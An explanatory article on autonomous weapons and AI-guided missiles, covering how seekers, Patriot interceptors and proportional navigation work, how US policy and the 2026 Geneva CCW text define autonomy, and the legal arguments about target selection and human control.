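# Autonomous weapons and AI-guided missiles: how they change course, what counts as autonomous, and the arguments about their risks

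## How guided weapons, interceptors and targeting decisions work

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. A guided missile is a missile that can change its path after launch. The two categories partly overlap. Homing missiles have steered themselves since the years after the Second World War, mostly towards targets that a person had already chosen. Engineers and armed forces now apply artificial intelligence (AI) to both steering and target selection, and public argument often treats these as one development. They differ in whether the machine decides only how to reach a target or also what the target is. Here, a machine "decides" something when the output of its program settles the matter without a person's approval.

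### The parts of a guided missile

An unguided rocket cannot steer after launch, but a guided missile can. Its seeker, a radar, infrared or optical sensor, measures the direction of the target. Its guidance computer uses these noisy measurements to estimate where the target is going and calculates the turn needed to hit it. Small movable fins, called control surfaces, then push against the air to turn the missile, though some missiles use side thrusters or tilt the rocket exhaust instead. The missile repeats this cycle until impact.

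Seekers differ in where their signal comes from, which affects who chooses the target. A passive seeker detects heat or radio energy that the target gives off. A semi-active seeker follows the reflection of a beam that someone else points at the target, so whoever aims the beam largely makes the selection, as Palumbo (2010) points out in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, an overview of missile guidance. An active seeker has its own transmitter and needs no outside help after it has locked on. Palumbo describes a missile with an active seeker as "self-sufficient and autonomous", but in this engineering sense the word refers only to steering after lock-on, not to who chose the target.

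A missile can correct its own course without AI. Under the most common steering rule, proportional navigation, the missile turns in proportion to how fast the direction to its target is changing. Engineers developed this formula decades ago, and many missiles still use it or a close variant.

### One engagement, from detection to impact

One example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which Ukraine and US forces in the Middle East depend on and whose main steps are public. When its radar detects an object, the system calculates the object's speed, altitude and trajectory, tries to identify it, and works out whether it is likely to hit a protected area such as a base or a town, according to Defense News' *Patriot air defense interception is costly. Here’s how it works* (2026). Machines do nearly all of this, but people decide beforehand where to put the radar and what it should protect,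 and the crew can take over identification.

Next, a person or a computer must decide whether to fire at the object, a step called target selection. The crew works from the engagement control station, which NATO (2012) lists as the only manned station in a Patriot unit. An operator orders each launch in the system's semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the computers can start the launch themselves under settings the crew has chosen.

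Defenders have minutes, and sometimes seconds, to find and stop a ballistic missile (Novikov, *Why Russia’s ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses*, Associated Press, 2026). A warhead travelling at five times the speed of sound, roughly 1.7 kilometres a second, covers 50 kilometres in about half a minute. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, has said that Patriot intercepts ballistic missiles in automatic mode (*Why can't Patriot always stop Russia's Iskander-M missiles?*, RBC-Ukraine, 2025). His remark suggests that crews do not normally approve each shot by hand against the fastest targets, though it does not establish how much they can still veto in the seconds available.

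No person steers the interceptor after launch. In the boost phase, it accelerates towards a point that computers calculated in advance and tracks its position with instruments that measure its own motion. In the midcourse phase, the ground radar sends updates about the target and the interceptor adjusts its path. The terminal phase begins between tens of seconds and a few seconds before impact, when the interceptor's seeker takes over and the guidance system corrects the remaining error. Near the end, the interceptor may have to turn as hard as it can.

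The warhead determines how accurate that final correction must be. The older PAC-2 interceptor explodes close to the target and sprays it with fragments, so its miss distance (the smallest gap between the two during the engagement) can be as large as the lethal radius of the blast. The PAC-3 has to collide with the target, and Palumbo notes that the miss distance for such a missile must be very small.

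Patriot automates all course correction and, in automatic mode, much of target selection. Few people find this as troubling as a drone that hunts soldiers, because Patriot's targets are mostly objects already flying towards the people the battery protects. But they can also include misidentified aircraft with crews on board.

### How predictable the path is

A missile is easiest to intercept when computers can predict its path early. The main types of missile differ a good deal in how early this is possible.

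A ballistic missile burns its rockets at the start and then coasts along an arc, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) describes. In the classic case, only gravity and air resistance act on the warhead after the burn, so a defender who has tracked the first part of the arc can calculate the rest. A cruise missile flies more like a pilotless aircraft. It has an engine, gets its lift from the air for most of the journey, and can turn at any point.

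A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, like a ballistic warhead, and then glides through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic warheads are just as fast, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on hypersonic boost-glide weapons identifies the glide vehicle's ability to change course after release as the key difference. The vehicle turns by rolling to one side, so that part of its lift pulls it sideways. It then sinks into denser air, where greater drag reduces its speed and range. *Quantification of Hypersonic Missile Capabilities using the Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Simulator* (Tracy, Wright and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the vehicle loses 10 to 20 per cent of its speed just pulling out of its initial dive into level flight. As a result, a glide vehicle generally takes longer to arrive than a comparable ballistic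 missile.

Some weapons do not fit these labels neatly. Dunham and Wilson (2020), of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US government, surveyed 77 missile systems in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that most people would call ballistic. Only 26 could not manoeuvre after the boost phase. They conclude that the word "ballistic" has become misleading. That seems right, but their figures also support a milder reading, because another 15 systems manoeuvre only to strike more precisely and otherwise keep to a predictable arc. The other 36, a little under half, follow paths that a defender could not simply extrapolate. The survey also counts designs rather than missiles, and an army may own many missiles of one design and only a handful of another.

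Ukrainian and Western officials told the Financial Times that Russia has modified the Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles it fires at Ukraine so that they veer off course near their targets, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* (2025). Several reports point to new software, but *Iskander*, from the London defence institute RUSI, cautions that the causes remain unclear. Nothing in these accounts shows that the missiles use AI, or even that they detect the interceptor. Observers on the ground might not be able to tell whether a missile swerved because technicians had programmed it to before launch or because it was responding to an approaching Patriot.

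People use the phrase "AI-guided interception" for two different situations. In one, an interceptor uses AI to chase an attacking missile that manoeuvres. In the other, the attacking missile uses AI to react to an interceptor and dodge it. Dodging in response is harder in one respect than swerving on a timetable, because the missile needs some source of information about what is coming at it.

### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

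Most of what people now call AI uses neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results. It repeats this kind of arithmetic through many layers to produce an output, such as a score for how likely the picture is to contain a truck. The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first. Engineers then run the network on many examples with known answers, and after each batch a program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the network gives good answers on pictures like those it trained on. Nobody has written a rule for what a truck looks like, so it is hard to predict how the network will score a truck under a tarpaulin.

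Reinforcement learning trains a program to act when nobody can supply the right answer for each moment. The program tries different actions, usually in simulation, and receives a score. A simulated interceptor might gain points for passing close to its target and lose points for wasting fuel. Its first flights are mostly random, but training makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely. Over thousands or millions of simulated flights, this produces a steering method that no engineer wrote, often in the form of a neural network that turns seeker measurements into steering commands. One weakness is that the program learns to raise its score, which may differ from what its designers wanted. Another is that the simulation may leave out something important about the real world.

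A network that steers an interceptor and one that labels trucks in drone footage can be mathematically similar, but the first guides a weapon to a target and the second helps identify targets. A steering error makes the weapon miss, while a labelling error can send it accurately to the wrong place.

### Who picks the target

Before a long-range missile is launched at a fixed target, a person chooses the coordinates it will fly to. Increasingly, software helps produce the list of targets from which that person chooses.

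Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account from a group that monitors civilian harm, follows a fictional attack from the first sensor data to the strike and its aftermath. Algorithms search satellite images and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. A phone enters the area around one of them, a disused community centre, and sends a text message. Translation software renders part of it as "launching soon", which triggers an emergency procedure. Another program matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough for the system to class him as a member of the opposing army. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the classification. Commanders approve a surveillance drone, whose software labels the people loading trucks as military-aged males, and the analyst recommends a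 strike.

Airwars is a critic of these systems and created the story to show how they fail, so it isn't evidence of how often they fail. The story is useful because it shows how people and machines divide the work. A person makes each formal decision, but almost everything that person knows came from a machine. The weapon in the story is not autonomous by the usual definitions, though it is harder to say whether the person meaningfully selected the target.

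Three standard terms describe the human role. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can step in, the human is *out of the loop*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons classifies "fire and forget" missiles as having a human in the loop because a person identified the target, even though the missiles home in on it without help. Airwars' analyst is also in the loop, despite having only three minutes. These terms describe a person's place in the process but give little indication of how much that person understands or has time to check.

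### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, regulates attacks whatever the weapon and does not prohibit AI. Three of its rules come up in nearly every argument about autonomous weapons. They appear in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that they bind every party to every armed conflict under customary law.

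Distinction means that a force may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The Protocol adds that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian, which is hard to reconcile with a cut-off of seven out of ten on an automatic risk score. Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No formula converts lives into military advantage, so someone has to judge each attack in the circumstances of the time. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules.

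The Protocol's rules on attacks apply to air-defence interceptors as well as to the missiles they target, because it defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence".

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) states that the legal duties fall on people, who cannot hand the required assessments over to machines. Commanders may use software to estimate a blast radius or likely damage to surrounding buildings, but in the ICRC's view they should treat the result as information and reach the legal conclusion themselves. This is easiest to apply when a person chooses a specific target shortly before launch, and it becomes harder as the time between the human decision and the impact grows. A commander who learns that a school bus has pulled up beside the target must cancel the attack if feasible, but cannot do so after launching a missile that accepts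 no commands in flight.

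## What counts as automated and what counts as autonomous

Under both American military policy and the description that diplomats agreed on in Geneva in September 2026, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who chose the target. Neither treats a missile as autonomous just because it accepts no commands after launch. Other writers care more about whether a machine can learn, or whether anyone can foresee what it will do. By those standards, some weapons that people regularly cite as autonomous are only automated.

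The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons a rule covers. A ban with a strict enough definition would cover no weapon that any army is known to use, while one with a loose definition would cover guns that warships have carried since 1980.

### The American definitions

The most common definition goes back to a directive that the US Department of Defense issued in 2012, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, a survey of states' proposed definitions. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the current version the first major update.

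Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and engaging means attacking. The 2012 text had "human operator" instead of "operator", but the change makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, so a simple circuit that picks out its own target qualifies even though an advanced program that flies to a target someone else picked does not.

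Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised". A person can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the weapon does not need that person's approval to attack. The directive classes these weapons as autonomous, though commentators often place them between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive still lets it find, track and identify possible targets on its own, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact. The operator has to keep control over which targets it attacks.

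The classification therefore depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. It excludes general classes of targets and types, such as one model of tank. So a drone that an officer sends against the four tanks behind a certain ridge is semi-autonomous. If the officer tells it to destroy any tank of a certain model it finds in a valley, it is autonomous, even though a person chose both the model and the valley.

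The directive's distinction is less clear for missiles that begin looking for their target only after launch. It classes these as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on how crews use the missile. If they fired the same missile into a stretch of sea where they only suspected there were enemy ships, it would be hard to distinguish from an autonomous weapon.

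Mines pose a different problem because, once armed, they attack whoever sets them off without an operator intervening. The directive deals with this by excluding mines, along with cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

### The Red Cross definition and the Geneva text

The ICRC's current definition, quoted in Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is shorter. It covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention". The ICRC has long called selecting and attacking targets a weapon's "critical functions". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), its report of an expert meeting, the ICRC argued that experience with weapons already in service could show where to set limits on autonomy. That argument makes sense only if some of those weapons already have autonomy in their critical functions,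 so the ICRC's concept was not limited to future weapons.

The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose group of governmental experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes paragraph 25 of the report, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other technology "operating together" and "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target. The engagement must be of a kind that results in loss of life and must happen "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

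This working description is not binding, but it is the nearest thing to an agreed international definition. A review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Shortly before the description was adopted, the chair of the group gave some explanations, which are recorded in a machine-generated United Nations transcript.

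According to the chair, the description depends on what a system can do. The group considered but did not adopt proposals based on the system's design purpose or primary function. The chair also explained that "specific group of targets", a phrase later in the paragraph, means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people set only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system still fits the description. This is very close to the American distinction between four particular tanks and any tank of a certain model.

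The word "lethal" caused disagreement for years. Opponents of the word argued that killing is an effect of using a weapon rather than a characteristic of the weapon, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A compromise in one draft stated that a system able to kill still fits the description even if it can also be used to destroy objects. The final text seems to achieve a similar result in a different way, since the chair explained that the words "is capable of" also apply to how the system engages targets. A naval gun used only against pilotless missiles would then still count if it could also kill the crew of an aircraft.

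A late change to the wording may matter more. The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station is not functionally integrated with the battery, because the battery can fire without the data. Things that merely operate together need not depend on each other in this way, but the chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors and launchers, the parts that spot a target, confirm it and fire may change from one attack to the next, so nobody could settle in advance which equipment made up the autonomous weapon.

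### Four tests for autonomy

Between them, these texts and their critics use four different tests of autonomy: whether a weapon acts without human intervention, whether it selects its own target, whether it learns, and whether its behaviour is unpredictable.

Freedom from human intervention is too broad a test of autonomy on its own. Once fired, a heat-seeking missile needs no further human action to reach its target, but neither does a ballistic missile or a bullet. The official definitions avoid this problem by requiring that a weapon both select and engage targets without human intervention.

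The target-selection test is better, but "selection" is hard to define. Sari shows this by following a target through NATO's planning process. Political leaders decide which sets of targets the force may consider. Analysts nominate and describe candidates, reviewers check the intelligence and the law, and commanders approve some of the candidates and rank them. Before anyone fires, the crew must confirm that the object they have found is the approved target. Selection is therefore a series of steps that narrow down the possible targets, and an autonomous weapon would normally take over only those near the end, by searching for objects that match a profile its operators have set.

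People therefore do part of the selecting even for an autonomous weapon. Sari concludes that definitions should focus less on how the words "identify", "select" and "engage" relate to each other, and more on how the operator and the system divide the work. That seems right, and it shows the problem with a common argument that a weapon cannot be autonomous if people chose the kind of target it attacks. It is usually assumed that no autonomous weapon sets its own target categories, and if so, the argument would mean that no weapon is autonomous.

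The Israeli Harpy is the standard example in this dispute. It is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Before launch, people choose the area and a range of radio frequencies. The Harpy flies there and searches for up to nine hours for radar signals within that range. When it detects one, it attacks the source. Nobody approves the strike, and at launch nobody may know which radar the drone will hit or whether it will find one.

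Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) accepts all of this but denies that the Harpy is fully autonomous. In his account, an automated weapon can only perform a set sequence of functions against a set category of targets. Examples include mines, shells that explode when they sense something nearby, and missiles that home in on radar transmitters. An autonomous weapon senses its surroundings and adapts to them, and the more advanced kind uses machine learning to keep revising what it does, including which targets it picks. Borsari considers the Harpy's behaviour predictable because it cannot learn or change the rules of its mission.

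*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Noah Tan, takes the opposite view and calls the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. "Arguably" is too cautious, because the Harpy's operators choose a class of target, and the directive states that a class is not a specific target group. The Harpy also counts as autonomous under the Geneva description, because the chair's explanation includes any system that picks its own objects from a category, and a strike on a manned radar can kill people.

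Borsari is using different tests, not simply making a mistake, but how well those tests work is open to question. Under his version of the learning test, no weapon counted as fully autonomous when he wrote, because he found no evidence that anyone had used a self-learning weapon in battle. Britain once used an even stricter test, reserving the term for weapons with something like human-level cognition. A government could support a ban on weapons defined in this way without giving up any it owned.

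The test also doesn't distinguish learning during training from learning in use. A neural network that recognises vehicles learns during training, but engineers can fix its weights before they install it, so that it learns nothing more in flight. This ensures that the program in the field is the one they tested. A drone with such a network could hunt vehicles across a whole district and still fail a test that required learning in use. A weapon can also choose a target without any machine learning. European Security & Defence's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) quotes the UN's disarmament office as saying that AI "is not a prerequisite" for an autonomous weapon.

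A deterministic program is not necessarily predictable, though Borsari treats the two terms as the same. A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. A network with fixed weights is normally deterministic in this sense, yet its output for an unfamiliar picture may surprise even its designers. The Harpy follows a simple rule, so anyone can predict that it will attack a radar in the chosen band, but nobody can tell from the rule which radar that will be or what will be next to it eight hours after launch. Borsari grants that the Harpy could still cause collateral damage, but to estimate civilian harm, a commander needs to predict the target and its surroundings as well as know the rule.

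Predictability may belong in the rules on use rather than in the definition. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a draft report that took this approach, which the Geneva group discussed in August 2026. The draft defined autonomous weapons by what they can do, and prohibited their use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law of war requires.

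### Five weapons compared

Unlike the Harpy, the Phalanx is a weapon that hardly anyone objects to. It is a radar-guided gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles and aircraft at close range. In automatic mode, it searches for and detects objects, evaluates whether they are threats, tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. Sari notes that it needs no operator input during this cycle. It entered service in 1980, long before the current kind of AI, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it.

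The table applies the four tests to the Phalanx, the Harpy and three other weapons. A pilot locks the heat-seeking missile on to an aircraft before firing. The vehicle-hunting drone receives an area and a general instruction to attack military vehicles, scores those it finds and strikes the one with the highest score. The dodging missile flies to coordinates that a person has set and uses AI to evade interceptors on the way. The drone and the dodging missile are hypothetical examples.

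| Weapon | Acts without further human intervention? | Selects the specific target? | Learns in use? | Hard to predict? | Category in the US directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile | Yes | No, the pilot does | No | Mostly not, though a decoy flare may draw it away | Semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes, though the crew can stop it | Yes, from objects that fit its criteria | No | Its rules are not; which object it will fire at may be | Operator-supervised autonomous |
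| Harpy | Yes | Yes, from radars in a set area and frequency range | No | The kind of target is not; the particular radar and the moment are | Autonomous |
| Vehicle-hunting drone | Yes | Yes | Not if engineers fix its weights beforehand | Yes | Autonomous |
| Dodging missile | Yes | No, a person sets the destination | Not if engineers fix its weights beforehand | The path is; the destination is not | Semi-autonomous |

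Two of the tests don't separate the five weapons in the table, because all of them act without further intervention once someone has fired them or switched them on, and none has to learn in use. Unpredictability does separate them, but it groups the dodging missile with the vehicle-hunting drone and makes the Phalanx look fairly predictable. Only target selection divides the weapons where the American directive does. The Geneva description appears to divide them in the same place, covering the Phalanx, the Harpy and the drone but not the two missiles.

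Small changes would move some of these weapons into a different category. If the drone instead sent its ranking to an operator, who picked a vehicle from the list, it would be semi-autonomous, even though its software would be just as capable and the operator might do little more than tap the top entry. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, worked roughly this way. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could identify and prioritise targets within those groups and continue if they lost the radio link.

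### Why a dodging missile can fall outside the definitions

The dodging missile could be the most sophisticated of the five weapons in the table and still belong in the same category as the heat-seeking missile. Suppose planners enter the coordinates of an airbase. The missile carries a sensor that can detect an approaching interceptor, and engineers have used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to swerve at the right moment. Its path can differ from one flight to the next. Because the missile senses its surroundings and adapts to them, it has a better claim to autonomy than the Harpy on CEPA's account.

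The test in the American directive is whether the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The missile meets it, because the airbase was the target at launch and remains the target after every swerve. The missile must detect the interceptor and, in a loose sense, identify it, but the interceptor is not a target because the missile applies no force to it and steers to avoid it. Under the Geneva description, a system must be able to identify, select and engage a target by itself, and nothing in the evasive program gives the missile that ability.

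An earlier paper, which the group's chair circulated in 2021 and Sari quotes, stated more explicitly that weapons with autonomy only in functions other than selecting and engaging targets "cannot be characterized as autonomous weapons systems". In September 2026 Türkiye said for the record that it understands the report's paragraph on human control to allow autonomous functions within a mission that a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript. The rest of the group did not formally endorse this reading, but dodging an interceptor is a clear case of self-protection.

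Hard turns slow the missile, and after several of them it might no longer be able to reach the airbase. If its program then looked for another military object within range and attacked it, the missile would be selecting a target and could count as autonomous, even if it flew no better than before. If it instead switched to a second set of coordinates that planners had approved before launch, it would probably remain semi-autonomous, because people would have selected both targets even though the machine chose between them. A missile that released a small weapon to destroy the interceptor would raise the question of whether it had selected the interceptor as a target.

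Evasion can still cause harm. A missile that uses up its energy swerving may fall short, perhaps on a town that its planned path would have cleared. The people who launch it still have to take feasible precautions against such harm, which is harder when nobody can predict the flight path. Definitions based on target selection were not written to cover this risk, which comes from how the missile steers.

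### Whether the American definitions need updating

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated version.

Tan wrote his Just Security article in response to that order. He thinks the directive's basic categories can stay but that their boundaries are too vague, and his best example concerns the specific target group. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. May the swarm now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation? And if it attacks something unlawfully, is the commander who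 approved the original target responsible?

Tan is less convincing when he argues that the directive only implies that a category such as "any armored vehicle" is too broad for a semi-autonomous weapon. The glossary explicitly rules out general classes, which also partly solves his puzzle. If the drones can distinguish the tanks that came from the formation, they are still pursuing the group that a person selected. Otherwise they are attacking tanks in general, and the swarm has become autonomous in mid-flight. A commander in a hurry would have good reason to treat the swarm as still semi-autonomous, so Tan is right that the Pentagon should spell this out.

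He also discusses weapons that can do more than their users allow. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in while the drone carries out the whole mission. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who must decide whether each attack goes ahead. Tan concludes that autonomy depends both on whether a weapon can act alone and on whether its users choose to let it. The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend them to do, so a drone that could attack alone but always waits for permission arguably fits both definitions. The Geneva description is based only on capability, so the drone would seem to qualify as autonomous under it if the need for permission is a policy that a software setting could remove.

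Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington research institute, want a larger change to the definition. They would extend it to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or elsewhere. They argue that the decision to attack is moving from the drone to the software that commands it. That software combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once.

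This may be a smaller change than it sounds for software that sends drones to attack without a person deciding in between. Lawyers and armed forces generally count equipment that directly enables a weapon to work as part of the "weapon system", and Sari's examples include computing and control equipment. If a person does make the decision, Sari would call the software a decision-support system, because it informs that decision and applies no force itself. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, go much further in one passage and would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include the program in Airwars' fictional strike that gave a man a risk score of seven out of ten. There may be good reasons to regulate such a program, but calling it an autonomous weapon would hide the fact that a person approved the attack, and so also the question of whether that approval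 was a meaningful check.

Some disputes over whether a weapon is autonomous are about facts, so better wording would not settle them. Tan describes Russia's V2U drone as reportedly able to find, select and attack a target without an operator. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy of this kind and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. But later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon's definition is clear enough to classify the V2U once someone establishes what its software does.

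### The objection from long-accepted defences

A definition based on target selection includes the Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode. Navies rely on such defences because a missile may leave the crew too little time to approve each shot, so the definition would be absurd if it implied that every autonomous weapon should be abolished. CEPA's Borsari argues that armies will probably confine autonomous attacks to narrow sets of targets, and that this weakens the case for an outright ban.

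One solution is to narrow the definition to exclude the accepted weapons. The learning test would do this, but it would also exclude the Harpy and quite possibly the vehicle-hunting drone. A test based on defensive purpose would exclude the Phalanx more neatly. But the Phalanx can still pick out aircraft by itself when its ship sails towards another country's coast, so the Geneva group had a fair reason to look at capability instead.

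The other way is to keep the definition broad and write different rules for different uses. The American directive, for example, exempts operator-supervised weapons from its special high-level review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The ICRC proposes broader rules of this kind, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out targets such as a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. Under these rules the Phalanx and the Harpy would both be autonomous weapons, but militaries could still use them against the targets they were built for.

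This answers most of the objection. Long service does not make a weapon any less autonomous, and calling it autonomous need not be a criticism. The ICRC's restriction lowers the risk that a lawful target will have become a civilian one by the time of the strike, but it cannot make the machine identify its target correctly. A civil airliner was never a lawful target, so the restriction does not protect its passengers if a ship's computer misidentifies it as a bomber.

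## How a missile senses a manoeuvre and corrects its course

Whether a person or a machine chose the target, it may turn before the missile reaches it. Homing missiles correct for this mainly with a short formula that involves no AI and does not predict what the target will do next. The formula has limits, and a learned system could reduce some of them.

### The collision triangle

Sailors learn that if another ship stays on the same compass bearing as it gets closer, the two ships will collide, whichever way the other ship is pointing. They change course to avoid this. An interceptor uses the same rule to hit its target, steering to keep the target's bearing constant as the distance shrinks.

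Suppose an interceptor is 10 kilometres due south of a target that is flying east at 750 metres a second. The interceptor flies at 1,250 metres a second on a course that carries it east at 750 metres a second and north at 1,000. Because both are moving east at the same speed, the target stays due north of the interceptor, and the gap closes at 1,000 metres a second. They meet after ten seconds, 7.5 kilometres east of where the target started. The two flight paths and the original gap form the collision triangle, with sides of 7.5, 12.5 and 10 kilometres.

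A simpler method is to keep the missile pointed straight at the target. *Guidance and Control*, a US naval training text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, calls this a pursuit path. It works against slow targets and in chases from behind. Against a fast target crossing in front, the path bends more and more sharply towards the end, and the missile may be unable to turn tightly enough. A collision course is much straighter. If the target manoeuvres at constant speed, a missile that stays on a collision course never has to turn harder than the target does. Its drawback is that the guidance system has to predict where the target will be, and each turn by the target makes the last prediction wrong.

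### Proportional navigation

Proportional navigation gets the missile close to a collision course without calculating the meeting point. The seeker measures the line-of-sight rate, which is how fast the direction to the target is turning. If the rate is zero and the range is shrinking, the missile is on a collision course. If the line of sight is swinging to the left, the missile turns left until the swing dies away. The rule is:

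a = N × Vc × (line-of-sight rate)

Here a is the sideways acceleration that the guidance computer commands, and Vc is the closing speed, or how fast the distance between the missile and its target is shrinking. N is a number without units that sets how strongly the missile responds. The line-of-sight rate is in radians per second, and one radian is about 57 degrees.

Now suppose that the target in the example slows down, so that its eastward speed drops from 750 to 650 metres a second. The interceptor, still moving east at 750, starts to get ahead of it by 100 metres every second. Seen from 10 kilometres away, the target drifts west at 100 ÷ 10,000, or 0.01 radians per second, which is a little over half a degree. With N = 3 and a closing speed of 1,000 metres a second:

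a = 3 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 30 metres per second squared

This is about 3 g, or three times the acceleration due to gravity. The interceptor turns west, the drift shrinks, and the ordered acceleration shrinks with it. If the interceptor had held its old course, it would have missed by about a kilometre.

In this calculation, the computer measures a change in the direction of the line of sight and responds in the same way whatever the cause. A gust that pushed the interceptor sideways or a slightly inaccurate launch would also have made the line of sight turn, and would have led to the same kind of correction. The phrase "senses a manoeuvre" therefore slightly overstates what such a missile does, since its computer never establishes that the target has manoeuvred.

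Very simple hardware can carry out proportional navigation. In early versions of the Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking missile, a spinning mirror served as both seeker and gyroscope. Electronics produced a voltage that kept the mirror pointed at the heat source, and an amplified version of that voltage moved the fins. Biologists have found that proportional navigation also describes how two species of predatory fly catch their prey.

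Every method of hitting a moving target relies on an assumption about how the target will move. As FAS explains, someone who fires a bullet assumes that the target will keep moving as before throughout the bullet's flight. A homing missile needs this assumption to hold only for the moment until its seeker takes the next measurement. A target that turns just after a measurement still gains something, but much less than it would against a bullet.

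### Why an interceptor can still miss

The seeker's measurements are noisy, and the line-of-sight rate is especially sensitive to noise because it is calculated from directions measured at different moments. Suppose a seeker takes two readings a tenth of a second apart and one is wrong by a thousandth of a radian, the angle a one-metre object spans at one kilometre. The line of sight will appear to turn at 0.01 radians per second even if the target has not manoeuvred. This is the same rate as in the worked example, so the interceptor would begin an unnecessary 3 g turn.

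To prevent this, engineers combine many readings in a filter, a program that estimates the true motion from noisy data. The filter takes time to respond because the start of a real turn looks much like another bad reading. Engineers can shorten this delay, but the filter will then pass on many false changes. Against a manoeuvring target, the delay in estimation can be the largest source of error. The computer and fins add further delays, as does the airframe, because a missile has to swing its body round before it starts to change course.

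Elementary physics shows why fractions of a second matter. An object that accelerates steadily moves a distance of half its acceleration multiplied by the square of the time. A target accelerating sideways at 5 g, or about 49 metres per second squared, therefore shifts in half a second by:

½ × 49 × 0.5² ≈ 6 metres

In one second, the turning target shifts sideways by about 24 metres, four times as far as in the first half-second. After that first half-second it is already moving sideways at about 25 metres a second, so it continues to drift even if it stops turning.

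The interceptor may have time to correct the six-metre error. If it doesn't, fragments from a PAC-2 might still damage the target, but a PAC-3 would probably miss, because the body of a ballistic missile is narrow. Investigators who examined wreckage in Ukraine found that the North Korean KN-23 is 1.1 metres across, according to *Assessing the Maneuverability of North Korea’s KN-23/Hwasong-11A SRBM* (2026), published by 38 North, an American website about North Korea.

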